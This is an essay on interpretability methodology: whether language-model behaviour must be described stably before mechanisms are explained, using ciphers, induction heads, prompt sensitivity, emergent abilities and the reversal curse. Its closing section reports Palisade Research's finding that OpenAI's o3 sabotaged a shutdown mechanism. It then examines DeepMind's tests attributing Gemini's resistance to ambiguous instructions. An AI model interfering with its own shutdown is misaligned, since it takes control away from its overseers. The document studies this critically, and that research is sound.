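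The frequency of the task mattered much less. On the original tests, o1 did about equally well on common and rare versions, but it got so many answers right that a difference might not have shown, so the researchers made two of the tasks harder. When every word in a list began with the letter "i", o1 was better at sorting the list alphabetically than in reverse. When the decoded sentence was improbable, it decoded better with a shift of 13 than with a shift of 12.

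They also counted the tokens o1 used, which OpenAI reports even though it hides the reasoning. On acronyms, o1 scored 100% with first letters and 99.9% with second letters, but it used far more tokens for the second letters. It also used more tokens for rare ciphers than for common ones. On the other three kinds of task, the counts were nearly the same for both versions.

Later work shows further improvement on common words. Chen, Huang and Chen (2026), in *Strategy-Induct*, tested models on seven-letter words in all 25 possible shifts. When simply asked to reason step by step, OpenAI's o3-mini decoded between 93.6% and 98.4% of them, depending on its reasoning setting. GPT-4o decoded 79.5%, and Llama 3.1 405B, a large open model from Meta, decoded 44.2%. But every answer was a common string of letters, so these results don't show whether o3-mini has trouble with improbable answers.

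*Towards Contamination Resistant Benchmarks* (2025) gives an example suggesting that the problem persisted in another reasoning model, DeepSeek-R1. The model decoded a message correctly but repeatedly flagged its answer as possibly wrong because the result "does not make sense in English". It then failed to encode a message with a shift of 3. The theory would predict this failure, since an encoded message is improbable text, but a single example is weak evidence. All of these models are also well behind the best systems of 2026.

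The results for o1 raise a difficulty for the theory. McCoy and colleagues explain its improvement by its training in reasoning, and its remaining sensitivity to probability by its training in predicting words. Before the test, they had allowed that o1 might be less affected or might still show the same patterns. If both outcomes fit the theory, researchers need to specify how much each kind of training should matter before they can use it to make a prediction that could prove false. That is hard for outsiders because companies keep many details of training secret.

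### Explaining a network by its history

The objective is only part of what training contributes. In The Gradient's *Interpretability Creationism* (2023), Naomi Saphra criticises researchers who study only the finished network and not how it developed. Her title refers to biology before Darwin. For centuries, Europeans thought that a bird raising a cuckoo chick was showing hospitality to an honoured guest. The cuckoo is exploiting the bird, but this is hard to see without considering how the cuckoo's habits evolved.

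Some structures in a network may be left over from an earlier stage of training and no longer serve the same purpose, like the human tailbone. Early in training, language models behave much like simple tables of which words follow which, and they learn more complicated patterns later. A researcher who finds a neat structure in the finished model might therefore be looking at a remnant. Interventions can help check this, but Saphra warns that they put the network into states that never occurred in training, where its erratic behavior may look like a meaningful result.

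She gives an example from her own research. Her co-authors had trained text classifiers many times from different random starting points, and the classifiers fell into distinct groups that handled new text differently. The researchers suspected that each group had settled on its own strategy, but one group might have been at an earlier stage and on its way to joining the other. They could not have ruled this out from the final models alone, so the evidence came from versions saved during training. Models near the centre of a group became more firmly attached to it, although some others did move to the better group.

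Saphra does not want this to replace other methods. She accepts that causal claims require interventions, and that researchers can make simple claims, such as that a certain neuron responds to a certain property, without looking at training. She advises repeating any analysis on several saved versions of the model, which is easy when the developer has released them.

### Why these theories still need descriptions of behaviour

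Someone who wants to describe behaviour first can reply that a theory about training has to predict some behaviour. McCoy and colleagues could test theirs only because they had well-defined tasks and ways to score them, and the choice of score mattered. o1's accuracy was almost as high on second-letter acronyms as on first-letter ones, and the difference appeared only in the number of tokens. In the study by Chen and colleagues, o3-mini's accuracy on ciphers fell from 98.4% to 24.6% under a different prompt, in which it had to choose a strategy first, mainly because it gave its answers in the wrong format. A theorist who took the lower figure as a measure of decoding would mostly have been explaining formatting errors.

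The theory also predicts the direction of an effect better than its size. Nobody could have worked out from the training objective that GPT-4 would score 51% on ordinary sentences and 13% on scrambled ones. The size is often what matters for practical decisions, such as whether to trust a model with unusual text.

This reply shows that theory and description depend on each other, but it doesn't show that description has to come first. Before they had seen any results, McCoy and colleagues had a reason to vary the probability of the answer. A researcher who was only collecting behaviours might have tested ciphers without thinking to vary it. Van Rooij and Baggio could accept the reply, since they advise using effects to test theories of a capacity.

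### When finding the mechanism changes what needs explaining

In *Discovering Complexity* (1993), the philosophers William Bechtel and Robert Richardson describe cases in which research on a mechanism led scientists to revise their account of the phenomenon they had set out to explain. They call this reconstituting the phenomenon. Early geneticists, for example, wanted to explain how visible traits such as eye colour pass from parents to offspring. Later researchers traced such traits to chains of chemical reactions, with different genes controlling different steps. Their new task was to explain how a gene controls a single reaction, usually through an enzyme.

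Carl Craver, another philosopher, says in *Explaining the Brain* (2007) that to characterise a phenomenon properly, a researcher has to know what sets it off, what prevents it, and how it varies with conditions. He describes two common mistakes, which are treating several phenomena as one and splitting one phenomenon into several.

Memory is a well-known case of lumping. In 1953 a surgeon removed parts of both temporal lobes from the brain of a patient known as H.M., who afterwards could not form lasting memories of events. Yet the psychologist Brenda Milner found that he improved from day to day at tracing a star while looking at his hand in a mirror, although he did not remember having practised. Learning a skill and remembering an event turned out to be separable. The surgery made this discovery possible, but Milner needed a behavioural test to establish it.

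Kästner and Crook (2024), in *Explaining AI through mechanistic interpretability*, apply the methods of this tradition to neural networks. Researchers break a phenomenon down into smaller functions (decomposition), look for the parts that carry them out (localisation), and try to rebuild the system from what they have learned (recomposition). They repeat these steps, revising their hypotheses each time. The paper's main example is Olah and colleagues' work on curve detectors. Kästner and Crook point out that the tests with artificial curves ruled out a rival explanation, that the neurons respond only to particular curved objects. They also consider the hand-built copy of the circuit a severe test of the team's account.

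They admit that this kind of research is expensive and may take several rounds before an explanation becomes stable. They do not want it to replace simpler methods, and think work on one will often help with the other. *The Cognitive Revolution in Interpretability* (Davies and Khakzar, 2024) similarly calls behavioural explanation and mechanistic interpretation "complementary rather than competing".

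Revising both together has its own danger. If researchers can change the definition of a behaviour whenever their mechanism fails to explain it, they can never find the mechanism wrong. The memory research avoided this because anyone could check the new distinction by testing patients, without knowing anything about temporal lobes. Researchers should likewise be able to check a revised description of a language model's behaviour using only inputs and outputs.

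### Copying and induction heads

The history of induction heads is a good test of these views because researchers on different sides can cite it as support. Holtzman and colleagues use it to argue for describing behaviour first, because Al-Rfou and colleagues reported copying in 2019, before anyone had identified the heads responsible.

The study that described those heads, *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (2021), took a different approach. Elhage and colleagues at Anthropic built simple transformers whose layers contained only attention heads. When a model had just one layer, they could tell from its weights what each head would do. Most of the heads copied tokens, in that attending to a token mainly made the model more likely to output it again.

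The team found a more powerful mechanism in two-layer models. Suppose "Ana Petrov" appears in a text and "Ana" appears again later. A head in the first layer passes information from each token to the next, so the position of "Petrov" records that "Ana" came before it. When the model reaches the second "Ana", a head in the second layer uses that record to find "Petrov" and copy it. The team called this second kind of head an *induction head*. It works even on random sequences of tokens, so it can't depend on which words usually go together. A one-layer model of this kind can't do this, because the second head uses the output of the first.

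People already knew that language models copy, which made the copying heads easy to recognise. But seeing models copy names did not suggest this two-step procedure, and a simpler kind of copying would also have explained the behaviour. Elhage and colleagues found the procedure by examining small models from the inside. Holtzman and colleagues are right that the behaviour was observed first, but they give too little credit to the work done inside the models.

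In 2022 Olsson and colleagues, also at Anthropic, published *In-context Learning and Induction Heads*. They studied more than thirty models and found that induction heads form during a short period early in training, when the models also suddenly become much better at using earlier text to predict later text. When they changed the network's design so that one-layer models could form induction heads, those models showed the same improvement. In small models with only attention layers, removing the heads greatly reduced the ability to use earlier text. For larger models the evidence was mostly correlational, as the researchers acknowledged.

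Saphra later called for studies like this one, in which much of the evidence comes from watching the heads and the behaviour develop together.

### Two meanings of "in-context learning"

Olsson and colleagues suggested that induction heads might be responsible for most in-context learning. Whether this is right depends on what "in-context learning" means. Brown and colleagues at OpenAI popularized the term in 2020 in the paper that introduced GPT-3. They used it mainly for few-shot learning, in which the prompt contains a few worked examples and the model has to solve a new one. Researchers measure few-shot learning by the share of answers the model gets right.

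Olsson and colleagues measured something broader, which was how much better a model predicts text when it has more of the text to go on:

score = average loss at the 500th token − average loss at the 50th token

*Loss* is the negative logarithm of the probability the model gave to the token that actually came next, so a lower loss means a better prediction. In their models, the score settled at around −0.4 over a wide range of sizes, which means that a model typically gives the right token about one and a half times as much probability late in a text as it does early on.

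The two measurements can give different results. In a long article about Ana Petrov, a model improves its score by copying her surname each time it comes up, although it has not learned a task. In a prompt that pairs "big" with "small" and "fast" with "slow", then gives "hot", the right answer is "cold", which a head that only copies cannot supply because the word has not appeared in the prompt.

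In *Function Vectors in Large Language Models* (2023), Todd and colleagues found attention heads that seem better suited to the second case. They averaged the activity of a small number of heads over many prompts with examples of the same task, such as giving a word's opposite. When they added the result to the model's activity on a new prompt with no examples, the model often did the task.

Yin and Steinhardt (2025), in *Which Attention Heads Matter for In-Context Learning?*, compared these function-vector heads with induction heads in 12 language models. Removing the function-vector heads hurt few-shot learning much more than removing the induction heads, especially in the larger models. They also found that many of the function-vector heads had begun as induction heads earlier in training, which a researcher who looked only at the finished model would miss.

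Induction heads still matter for some few-shot tasks. Crosbie and Shutova (2024), in *Induction Heads as an Essential Mechanism for Pattern Matching in In-context Learning*, removed a small share of them from two larger models. Accuracy at recognising abstract patterns fell by up to about 32%, to near chance. The choice of task could explain part of the difference from Yin and Steinhardt's results. The overlap between the two kinds of head could also explain part of it, since removing one kind may remove some of the other.

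Studying mechanisms therefore gave researchers good reason to stop treating in-context learning as one behaviour. In Craver's terms, they had lumped two behaviours together. The new distinction is easy to check from outputs, since both measurements use only those. Few-shot learning improves a great deal as models get larger, while Olsson and colleagues' score hardly changes, so someone who had compared the two measurements carefully might have separated the behaviours without looking at any attention heads.

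Such a comparison would have made it clearer in 2022 which behaviour induction heads explain, but it would not have shown how the heads work. Waiting for it would have delayed a discovery that has held up well.

### Letting the problem choose the method

In *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (December 2025), Nanda, Engels and colleagues on Google DeepMind's interpretability team say they have moved away from trying to reverse-engineer networks completely. They now start with a problem that matters for AI safety and choose a measurable task to check whether they are making progress. They then try the simplest method that might work, such as changing the prompt, reading the model's written reasoning or training a probe. They rely on more complicated methods only if those work better.

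Disappointing results with sparse autoencoders contributed to the change. Earlier in 2025, the team had tried to detect harmful intent in users' requests, and simple probes on the model's activity had done better than probes on the autoencoders' features.

The team's work on shutdown shows how the approach can rely on behaviour alone, without looking inside the model. Palisade Research, an organisation that tests AI systems for dangerous behaviour, had reported that some models interfered with a script that was about to shut them down mid-task. Some people took this as a sign of a drive for self-preservation. Rajamanoharan and Nanda (2025) examined the behaviour in Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro by reading its reasoning and rewording its instructions. The model seemed to be treating the shutdown as an obstacle to finishing the task. When the instructions said clearly that allowing the shutdown took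 priority, it complied.

The same rule can also lead researchers to examine a model's internals. When Sonnet 4.5 refused to blackmail an executive, its outputs showed no sign that it had recognised the scenario as fictional, so researchers could not have discovered this just by reading the outputs more closely.

Nanda and colleagues leave some room for exploration without a fixed goal, which is how researchers found the strings that models could not repeat. The rest of their work depends heavily on choosing the right measurable task. A team that wanted to understand how models learn from examples, but measured its progress by the loss on late tokens, could spend months improving its account of copying instead.

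## When a behaviour is stable enough to explain

A behaviour measured by a task is worth explaining only if it survives changes that shouldn't affect it. *Stability* is the degree to which a behaviour survives such changes. A behaviour can persist when researchers reword the prompt but vanish when they score the answers differently, or it can pass every test on one model and be missing from the next version. Researchers therefore have to test separately for changes in wording, scoring, model version and model family.

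### Wording

Sclar, Choi and colleagues (2023), in *Quantifying Language Models' Sensitivity to Spurious Features in Prompt Design*, measured how trivial changes to a prompt's layout affect accuracy. Across 53 tasks, they varied only details such as the capitalisation of a label like "Passage", the punctuation after it and the spacing. For each task they recorded the *spread*, the accuracy under the best layout minus the accuracy under the worst. With only ten layouts per task, the median spread was 7.5 percentage points. The largest spread was 76 points, for LLaMA-2-13B, an open model from Meta.

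Layout could also reverse a comparison between two models. If either LLaMA-2-13B or the larger LLaMA-2-70B led by at least 2 points under one layout, there was a 14% chance that another layout would put it at least 2 points behind.

Those models are old, and the scoring may account for some of the spread. Sclar and colleagues mostly counted an answer as right if the model gave it a higher probability than the other allowed answers. In *Flaw or Artifact?*, Hua, Tang and colleagues (2025) tested seven models from 2024 and 2025 with twelve prompt templates. They compared older scoring methods, including this one and fixed rules for extracting answers, with asking a second model whether the answer meant the same as the correct one. On one set of science questions, the standard deviation of accuracy across templates for Google's Gemma-2 was 28 points under the older scoring and half a point with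 the second model as judge. They conclude that much of the reported sensitivity comes from the scoring.

Their own figures show that some of it does not. People also checked Gemma-2's answers to 50 questions from GPQA Diamond, a set of very hard science questions. The verdict on whether the model was right stayed the same under all twelve templates for only 52% of them. The gains and losses in correct answers largely cancelled out in the average, so someone explaining Gemma-2's overall accuracy could ignore this variation. Anyone explaining how it solves a particular question would have to account for it.

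Other researchers have asked whether models express the same values and preferences when questions are reworded. In 2025 Mazeika and colleagues reported that large models choose between pairs of outcomes so consistently that they appear to have a system of values. Tests on newer models mostly find steady choices as long as the situation stays the same. In *Do Language Models Share Your Doctor's Priorities?* (2026), Chandak, Alkin and colleagues put 50 medical dilemmas to 12 models ten times each, using the same wording every time. Eleven of the models made the same recommendation all ten times in at least half the cases, including many that divided a panel of doctors. *When Protection Overrides Consequences* (2026) reports on 262 reworded prompts, one of which asks whether to bring a dog in a waterproof coat or an unframed watercolour out of the rain first. The rewording made no statistically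 reliable difference to how often four models put the dog, or its equivalent in the other prompts, first.

Changing the task around a question can affect a model's answers much more than paraphrasing the question. In *LLMs Contain Multitudes*, Trhlik, O'Flynn and colleagues (2026) had five models compare countries, for example on which has the more interesting culture. They asked each question on its own and as part of writing a news article, a school essay, a Reddit post or a video script. For a Llama model with 70 billion weights, the ranking of countries changed significantly in 37% of the comparisons between tasks. Paraphrasing the questions changed the ranking significantly in 10% of comparisons, and changing the amount of randomness did so in 5%, about the rate expected by chance. Of the five models, Claude Sonnet 4.6 was the most sensitive to the task.

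In a second experiment, the models chose between 50 outcomes, such as saving lives and receiving money. Their broad ranking of the outcomes hardly changed between tasks, with an average correlation of 0.96. But for a typical pair of outcomes, the rate at which a model would trade one for the other was about two and a half times as high in one task as in another. It is therefore fairly safe to say that a model prefers saving a life to receiving money, but any particular sum it places on a life applies only to a particular task.

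Nguyen and Ahmad (2026), in *Measurement Validity in LLM Cultural Alignment*, propose a formula for deciding whether such measurements mean anything. They gave 12 models ten questions from international surveys of values, and calculated a noise-to-signal ratio for each model on each question:

NSR = (σ_seed + σ_prompt) / σ_culture

Here σ_seed is the standard deviation of a model's answers to the same prompt in repeated runs, σ_prompt is the standard deviation across 30 versions of the prompt, and σ_culture is the standard deviation between the models' average answers. In an invented example, repeated runs vary by 0.3 points, rewordings by 0.9 and the models by 1.0. The ratio is then 1.2, so the noise exceeds the differences between models. The noise exceeded these differences for 49 of the 117 combinations of model and question with usable answers.

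Nguyen and Ahmad's ratio shows whether someone can tell models apart, which is a narrower question than whether a behaviour is stable. If every model gives almost the same answer to a question, σ_culture is close to zero and the ratio is very large, even if no rewording moves any model by more than a fraction of a point. Their most robust result is a shared behaviour of this kind. Under neutral prompts, every model that answered enough questions landed in the self-expression half of the cultural map. Anyone who wants to explain what one model does therefore needs a different comparison.

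A behaviour can also persist when questions are reworded, while its details change. *Language Non-Invariance in the Ideological Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026) reports that the language of a political questionnaire affects models' answers under two different wordings, but the size of the effect, and sometimes its direction, depends on the wording. One shift of 2.1 points in GPT-3.5's economic position almost disappeared when the researchers paraphrased the questions.

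### Scoring

The options a test allows can create a behaviour or hide one. Mazeika and colleagues found that GPT-4o, when forced to choose, valued lives in some countries above lives in others. Khan, Casper and Hadfield-Menell (2025), in *Randomness, Not Representation*, repeated the comparison with 11 countries on two response scales. On a four-point scale with no middle option, GPT-4o again favoured some countries. On a five-point scale with the option "No preference", it chose that option every time.

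Khan and colleagues take this as a warning against reading deep biases into forced choices. But the result doesn't show that the forced choices were random, since a person who claims to have no preference may still choose predictably under pressure. GPT-4o appears to have two behaviours, refusing to rank lives when refusal is an option and ranking them when it has to choose. A mechanism that explains one would not necessarily explain the other.

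The best-known dispute about scoring concerns *emergent abilities*, which small models seem to lack and larger ones seem to acquire suddenly. Researchers reported many of these in 2022, including multi-digit arithmetic. Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo argued in *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?* (2023) that the suddenness often comes from how answers are scored. Suppose an answer is ten tokens long, and a model gets each token right with the same probability and makes independent errors. Its chance of getting the whole answer right is then its per-token accuracy raised to the tenth power.

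| Accuracy per token | Expected number of wrong tokens | Probability that all ten are right |
|---|---|---|
| 0.80 | 2.0 | 0.11 |
| 0.85 | 1.5 | 0.20 |
| 0.90 | 1.0 | 0.35 |
| 0.95 | 0.5 | 0.60 |

The model improves by the same amount in every row, and the number of wrong tokens falls in a straight line. *Exact-match accuracy*, which counts only perfect answers, rises from 0.11 to 0.60 over the same range. For longer answers, accuracy stays near zero for longer and then rises more steeply. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) describes the extreme case, in which the score records only whether an underlying quantity has passed a threshold. That quantity can grow steadily while the score jumps from 0 to 1.

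Exact match is often the right score for a user, because a telephone number with one wrong digit is useless, but it is a bad guide to what happened inside the network. Someone who saw only the last column might look for a circuit that appears at a particular model size, even though nothing sudden happened in this example.

Others reply that some abilities do appear abruptly. *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective* (2024) relates performance to training loss instead of model size. It uses two multiple-choice exams to test versions of models saved during training. Besides accuracy, it reports two measures that can show gradual progress. One is the probability the model gave to the right option, and the other is the Brier score, which is based on the squared distance between the model's probabilities and the ideal ones. Even so, all three measures improved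 markedly only once the loss had dropped below a certain level.

This is good evidence against explaining every jump by the score. It is less clear what the models learned at that point, because a multiple-choice exam requires a model to know the subject and to answer with a letter, and a sudden gain could come from either. The proposed new definition is also very broad. It counts an ability as emergent if models with higher loss lack it and models with lower loss have it, which could be true of an ability that grows gradually.

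A model's behaviour can also depend on chance differences between training runs. In *Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities* (2025), researchers trained small models to add numbers, changing only the random seed that sets the starting weights and the order of the data. They scored each model by its largest error on any token, a measure without a threshold. The models still fell into two groups, so the scoring alone did not cause the split. Laboratories usually train a large model only once at each size, so an apparent jump from one size to the next might partly reflect which group each run fell into by chance.

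Some abilities therefore do arrive suddenly, and *Evidence of Phase Transitions in Small Transformer-Based Language Models* (2025) notes that Schaeffer and colleagues allowed for this. Replotting the results with a gradual score is an easy way to check whether there is a sudden change to explain. Induction heads pass this check because Olsson and colleagues measured the accompanying improvement as a difference in loss, which is a gradual score.

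### Version

In July 2023 Chen, Zaharia and Zou reported in *How Is ChatGPT's Behavior Changing over Time?* that GPT-4's accuracy at judging whether particular numbers were prime had fallen from 97.6% in the March version to 2.4% in the June version. Many readers concluded that OpenAI had damaged its best model.

The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor noticed that every number in the test of GPT-4 was prime. In *Is GPT-4 Getting Worse over Time?* (2023), they tried composite numbers and found that the March version called nearly all of those prime too, while the June version called nearly everything composite. The June version's lower score on the original test therefore need not mean that it had lost any ability.

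| What the model always answers | Accuracy on primes | Accuracy on composites | Accuracy on equal numbers of each |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Prime" | 100% | 0% | 50% |
| "Composite" | 0% | 100% | 50% |

Neither model in the table can recognise primes, yet replacing one with the other produces a drop of 100 points on a test that contains only primes. The drop comes from a change in the model's default answer, so the right question is what caused that change. A researcher who assumed that the model had lost an ability might instead have compared the two networks in search of a missing arithmetic circuit.

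When Chen, Zaharia and Zou later tested GPT-4 on equal numbers of primes and composites, its accuracy still fell, from 84% to 51%. They attributed part of the fall to the June model less often following instructions to reason step by step. The 84% doesn't fit easily with Narayanan and Kapoor's result, since a model that calls nearly every number prime would score about 50%. The choice of composites may explain the difference, as even numbers are much easier to recognise than products of two large primes. GPT-4 may have become worse at the task as well as changing its default answer, but the original test could not distinguish between the two.

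The same study reported that the share of GPT-4's coding answers that could be run directly fell from 52% to 10%. Narayanan and Kapoor pointed out that the newer version had started to put formatting marks around its code. The test counted answers with these marks as failures, and nobody had checked whether the code itself was worse.

Newer work separates changes in ability from changes in default more systematically. *Sensitivity or Criterion?* (2026) measures when language models act, and distinguishes a model's *sensitivity* from its *criterion*. Sensitivity is how well the model tells situations that call for action from those that don't, and the criterion is the threshold a situation must reach before the model acts. The table compares similarly sized models from successive generations of two open families, Alibaba's Qwen and Google's Gemma.

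| Change of version | Sensitivity | Criterion |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B to Qwen3.5-9B | 0.44 to 0.66 | 2.78 to 2.88 |
| Qwen3-32B to Qwen3.5-27B | 0.58 to 0.57 | 0.14 to 2.68 |
| Gemma 3 27B to Gemma 4 31B | 0.45 to 0.50 | 1.77 to 1.57 |

The smaller Qwen model became better at telling the situations apart and kept almost the same threshold for acting. The larger one remained as good at telling them apart, but its threshold rose sharply. Someone who only counted how often the larger model acted would see a big change and might mistake it for a change in understanding. The Gemma model changed little in either respect, so a new version does not always behave differently.

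Researchers can be sure of returning to an old version of a model only if the model is open. Even then, a mechanism they find in one saved version may not explain the behaviour of the next.

### Model family

With the Newformer in mind, Holtzman and colleagues want a set of output tests ready to run on any new model that takes in text. But a new architecture may not show the same behaviour as earlier ones, even if the same test can be run on it.

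The *reversal curse* illustrates this. In 2023 Berglund and colleagues reported that a model trained on a statement of the form "A is B" often cannot answer a question that requires "B is A". They fine-tuned models on invented facts, such as who composed a piece of music. The models could say what the person had composed but could not name the composer of the piece. In a test with real facts, GPT-4 could name a celebrity's parent 79% of the time, but when given the parent it could name the celebrity only 33% of the time. The models could reverse a statement when it was in the prompt, but not when they had only learned it in training. *Prompting as Scientific Inquiry* lists the reversal curse among the important discoveries that researchers made by studying only inputs and outputs.

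Berglund and colleagues found the effect in several model families and sizes. Later research suggests that it depends mainly on how a model is trained. In *Reverse Training to Nurse the Reversal Curse* (2024), Golovneva and colleagues trained models on text both in its normal order and with the words reversed, and these models did much better on reversed questions. In *Large Language Diffusion Models* (2025), Nie and colleagues trained a transformer called LLaDA to fill in missing tokens anywhere in a text instead of predicting the next one. They gave LLaDA and GPT-4o lines from well-known Chinese poems and asked for the next or preceding line. GPT-4o was far better at giving the next line than the preceding one. LLaDA did about equally well at both, and beat GPT-4o at giving the preceding line.

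LLaDA is a transformer, but it largely avoids the reversal curse. By the same reasoning, a recurrent network trained to predict text from left to right should show the curse even though its architecture is very different. The curse will therefore probably outlast the transformer if developers keep training models in that direction, and fade if they don't. This supports starting from the training task as much as it supports starting from behaviour.

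Other behaviours generalise even less across models. Sclar and colleagues found that the layouts that help one model are only weakly related to those that help another. The models Trhlik and colleagues studied also differed in whether they favoured richer or poorer countries.

Methods for studying models' internals have carried over to other architectures better than Holtzman and colleagues expected. In *Does Transformer Interpretability Transfer to RNNs?* (2024), Paulo, Marshall and Belrose tried three kinds of tool on Mamba and RWKV, two designs that read text in order and keep a fixed-size memory. The first steers a model by changing its activations, the second reads the model's prediction as it forms at each layer, and the third uses probes to recover correct answers from models trained to give wrong ones. Most of these worked. They need only activations to read or change, which every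 neural network has.

Particular circuits have a more mixed record. In *Investigating the Indirect Object Identification Circuit in Mamba*, Ensign and Garriga-Alonso (2024) tested Mamba on the GPT-2 study's task of naming the person who receives something. Mamba can do it, although it has no attention heads and so cannot contain Name Mover Heads. Patching suggested that one layer was a bottleneck, where the network shifts information about each name one position forward before storing it. In *Towards Universality*, Junxuan Wang and colleagues (2024) used sparse autoencoders to compare Mamba with a transformer and found the same kind of shift. They judged most features in the two networks similar and their induction circuits analogous, apart from that shift.

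In *Mechanistic Evaluation of Transformers and State Space Models*, Arora, Rathi and colleagues (2025) trained small networks to recall which value in a list belongs with which key, and found a larger difference between transformers and Mamba. Transformers used induction to store each pairing as they read it, whereas Mamba worked out the pairing only at the end of the text. Both could do the task, so testing accuracy alone would have missed the difference.

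Whether a mechanism carries over to another network depends on how detailed its description is. The list of 26 attention heads in GPT-2 small does not apply to Mamba. Researchers can look in any network for the procedure of finding a repeated name and giving the other one, though they may not find it. In Marr's terms, accounts at the algorithmic level can apply to more networks than accounts of physical parts. Detail matters for behaviours too, since "reverses facts badly" is more likely to hold in a new network than "answers best when a colon follows the label". Holtzman and colleagues are right that anyone can rerun an output test on a new design, but the evidence does not support a general rule that behaviours last longer than mechanisms.

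### What to report before looking for a mechanism

These cases suggest what a researcher should be able to tell readers about a behaviour before claiming to explain it:

- the comparison that defines the behaviour, including which inputs produce it, which similar inputs do not, and how large the difference is;
- how they chose the wordings, and the range of results across them as well as the average;
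- how much the answers vary when they repeat exactly the same prompt;
- the results under at least two scores, one of which can register gradual change, with a sample of answers that a person has read;
- the results on cases where the opposite answer is right;
- the exact version of the model, the date and the settings;
- which other versions, training runs and model families they tested, or that they tested none.

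Others have already proposed parts of this list. Sclar and colleagues recommend reporting a range across layouts instead of a single figure, and *AI Behavioral Science* recommends reporting the model version and the effect of paraphrasing. Khan and colleagues recommend that researchers register their tests before running them, which makes it harder to report only the wordings that worked. The cases with the opposite answer come from the dispute about primes.

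The list doesn't include a threshold for stability. A workable rule is that the difference to be explained should keep its direction and most of its size under changes that nobody thinks should matter. Suppose a model apologises in 60% of its replies to complaints and 20% of its replies to other requests, a difference of 40 points. If the difference stays between 31 and 47 points across ten rewordings, there is something general to explain. If it ranges from −10 to 70, a mechanism found with the original wording may explain the difference only for that wording, and the researcher should first find out which part of the wording matters.

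Some items on the list can wait until after the first intervention. The comparison, the wordings, the scores and the opposite cases determine what the behaviour is, so a mistake about any of them can misdirect the whole search. Other model versions and families affect only how widely the explanation applies. A researcher who claims to explain one saved model can test them later, as long as the paper's title doesn't imply that the explanation covers language models in general.

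The GPT-2 study would have done fairly well by this standard, with its three-name prompts for comparison, its fifteen templates and its two scores. A reader can tell from the gap between the scores that the circuit explains how the model chooses between two names, but not why it predicts a name at all. The prompts with doubled names would have counted as similar inputs, but the team thought of them only after finding the circuit. The standard can make clear what researchers have checked, though they may still have missed something.

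### Whether any behaviour would pass

One objection is that if researchers required perfect stability, no behaviour would qualify and they would never explain anything. Every regularity in a language model fails for some wording, and nobody can test every wording.

A behaviour can meet this standard without holding everywhere, as long as researchers report where it stops. The melting point of lead also depends on pressure and purity, so physicists explain it under stated conditions. The checks are also not very expensive. Sclar and colleagues searched 320 layouts per task on GPT-3.5 for an average of less than ten dollars per task. Tracing a circuit takes researchers far longer than running a few hundred extra prompts.

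A better objection is that instability can itself be regular. In the cipher results, for example, GPT-4's accuracy depended on how probable the answer was, and a theory predicted when the model would fail. According to *Evaluating and Explaining Prompt Sensitivity of LLMs Using Interactions* (2026), sensitivity to the prompt falls as models in the same series get larger, is lower in nearly all chat models than in the models they come from, and drops substantially when the prompt includes one worked example. Sclar and colleagues had found that none of these changes eliminated the sensitivity, which is compatible with a gradual decline. Context can also have regular effects. All five of Trhlik and colleagues' models moved towards countries of the Global South when writing video scripts, and towards the Global North when they answered the question on its own.

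A pattern of this kind can be a good target behaviour. *Understanding the Impact of Linguistic Realization Choices on LLM Stance* (2026), for example, uses causal tracing, a form of patching, to study why a change of wording shifts the position a model takes. The researcher is then describing the shift, which should also appear with a new set of statements and with a second way of scoring the answers. If rewording changes the answers unpredictably each time, there is not yet a pattern to explain.

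The degree of stability may also need explaining, because two models can behave alike in ordinary tests but differ in how easily someone can change them. In *How Does Post-Training Shape LLM Value Preferences?*, Liu, Xu and colleagues (2026) trained copies of Llama 3.1 8B on survey answers until they agreed more with Republicans than with Democrats. Some had leaned that way since the first stage of training, while others had been neutral and acquired the preference later. The researchers then tried to change the preference in five ways, some of which altered the prompt or the model's activity and others its weights. All five changed answers more often in the models that had acquired the preference later. With an instruction called Override, for example, those models changed 10% of their answers after two stages of training, compared with 2% for the others.

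The grouping was coarse, so the models with the longer history may also have had slightly stronger preferences to begin with. If training history does make the difference, a researcher who recorded only the final answers would have concluded that both sets of models behaved the same way. Pushing against the answers reveals the difference without access to the weights, and gives someone who has access a reason to compare the two sets of networks.

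## What goes wrong when the explanation comes before the behaviour is settled

In the 1680s the French writer Bernard de Fontenelle told a story about a seven-year-old boy in Silesia with a golden tooth. Reports of the tooth had spread in 1593, and scholars wrote books to explain it. In Fontenelle's version, nobody consulted a goldsmith until after the books were written, and the goldsmith found gold leaf over an ordinary tooth. *The golden tooth* (2008), a short item in the medical journal *BMJ*, quotes his advice: "Let us be well assured of the matter of fact, before we trouble ourselves" with the cause.

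In the real history, according to the Museum of Hoaxes' *The Boy with the Golden Tooth*, a professor of medicine called Jakob Horst examined the boy and tested the tooth with a touchstone, a dark stone on which gold leaves a visible trace. He found that the gold was real, though not as good as Hungarian gold, and then wrote 145 pages attributing the tooth to astrological causes. *Diagnosis, controversy, and technique* suggests that the boy probably had a gold crown, which would have been remarkable dentistry for the time. Horst did check that the tooth was gold before he explained it, but he needed to check that it had grown in the boy's mouth.

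Researchers who study neural networks have made similar mistakes. A better description of the model's outputs would have prevented some of them. For others, the researchers needed a better check on the tool they used to look inside the model.

### Shutdown resistance

In Palisade Research's shutdown experiment, a model controls a simulated computer and has to solve a series of maths problems, requesting each one with a command. Partway through, a message warns that the next request will shut the computer down, which would stop the model from finishing. Palisade reported that OpenAI's o3 often sabotaged the shutdown mechanism, sometimes even after being told to allow the shutdown. In October 2025, TRT World's *Advanced AI models show "survival-like" behaviours, researchers warn* said that models may be developing a "survival drive". Live Science's *AI models refuse to shut themselves down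 when prompted* used the same phrase.

That phrase attributes the behaviour to a motive. In Google DeepMind's *Self-preservation or Instruction Ambiguity?*, Rajamanoharan and Nanda's team tested this explanation by changing the instructions in a similar environment. They ran Gemini 2.5 Pro 1,000 times under each condition.

| Condition | Share of runs in which the model complied |
|---|---|
| No mention of shutdown before the message | 7% |
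| Advance instruction to allow a shutdown | 84% |
| Advance instruction that allowing shutdown takes priority over everything else | 100% |
| The same, plus a warning that a newer model will replace this one | 100% |
| Shutdown message only after the model has submitted its answers | 100% |

The last two rows are the strongest evidence against a survival drive. A model with such a drive should resist more when told that someone will wipe and replace it, and should still resist after it has finished its maths. Gemini did neither. Whenever it failed to comply after the advance instruction, its written reasoning cited a need to complete its task or save its progress. Given the same clear instructions, o3 and o4-mini made no attempts to avoid shutdown in 500 runs each.

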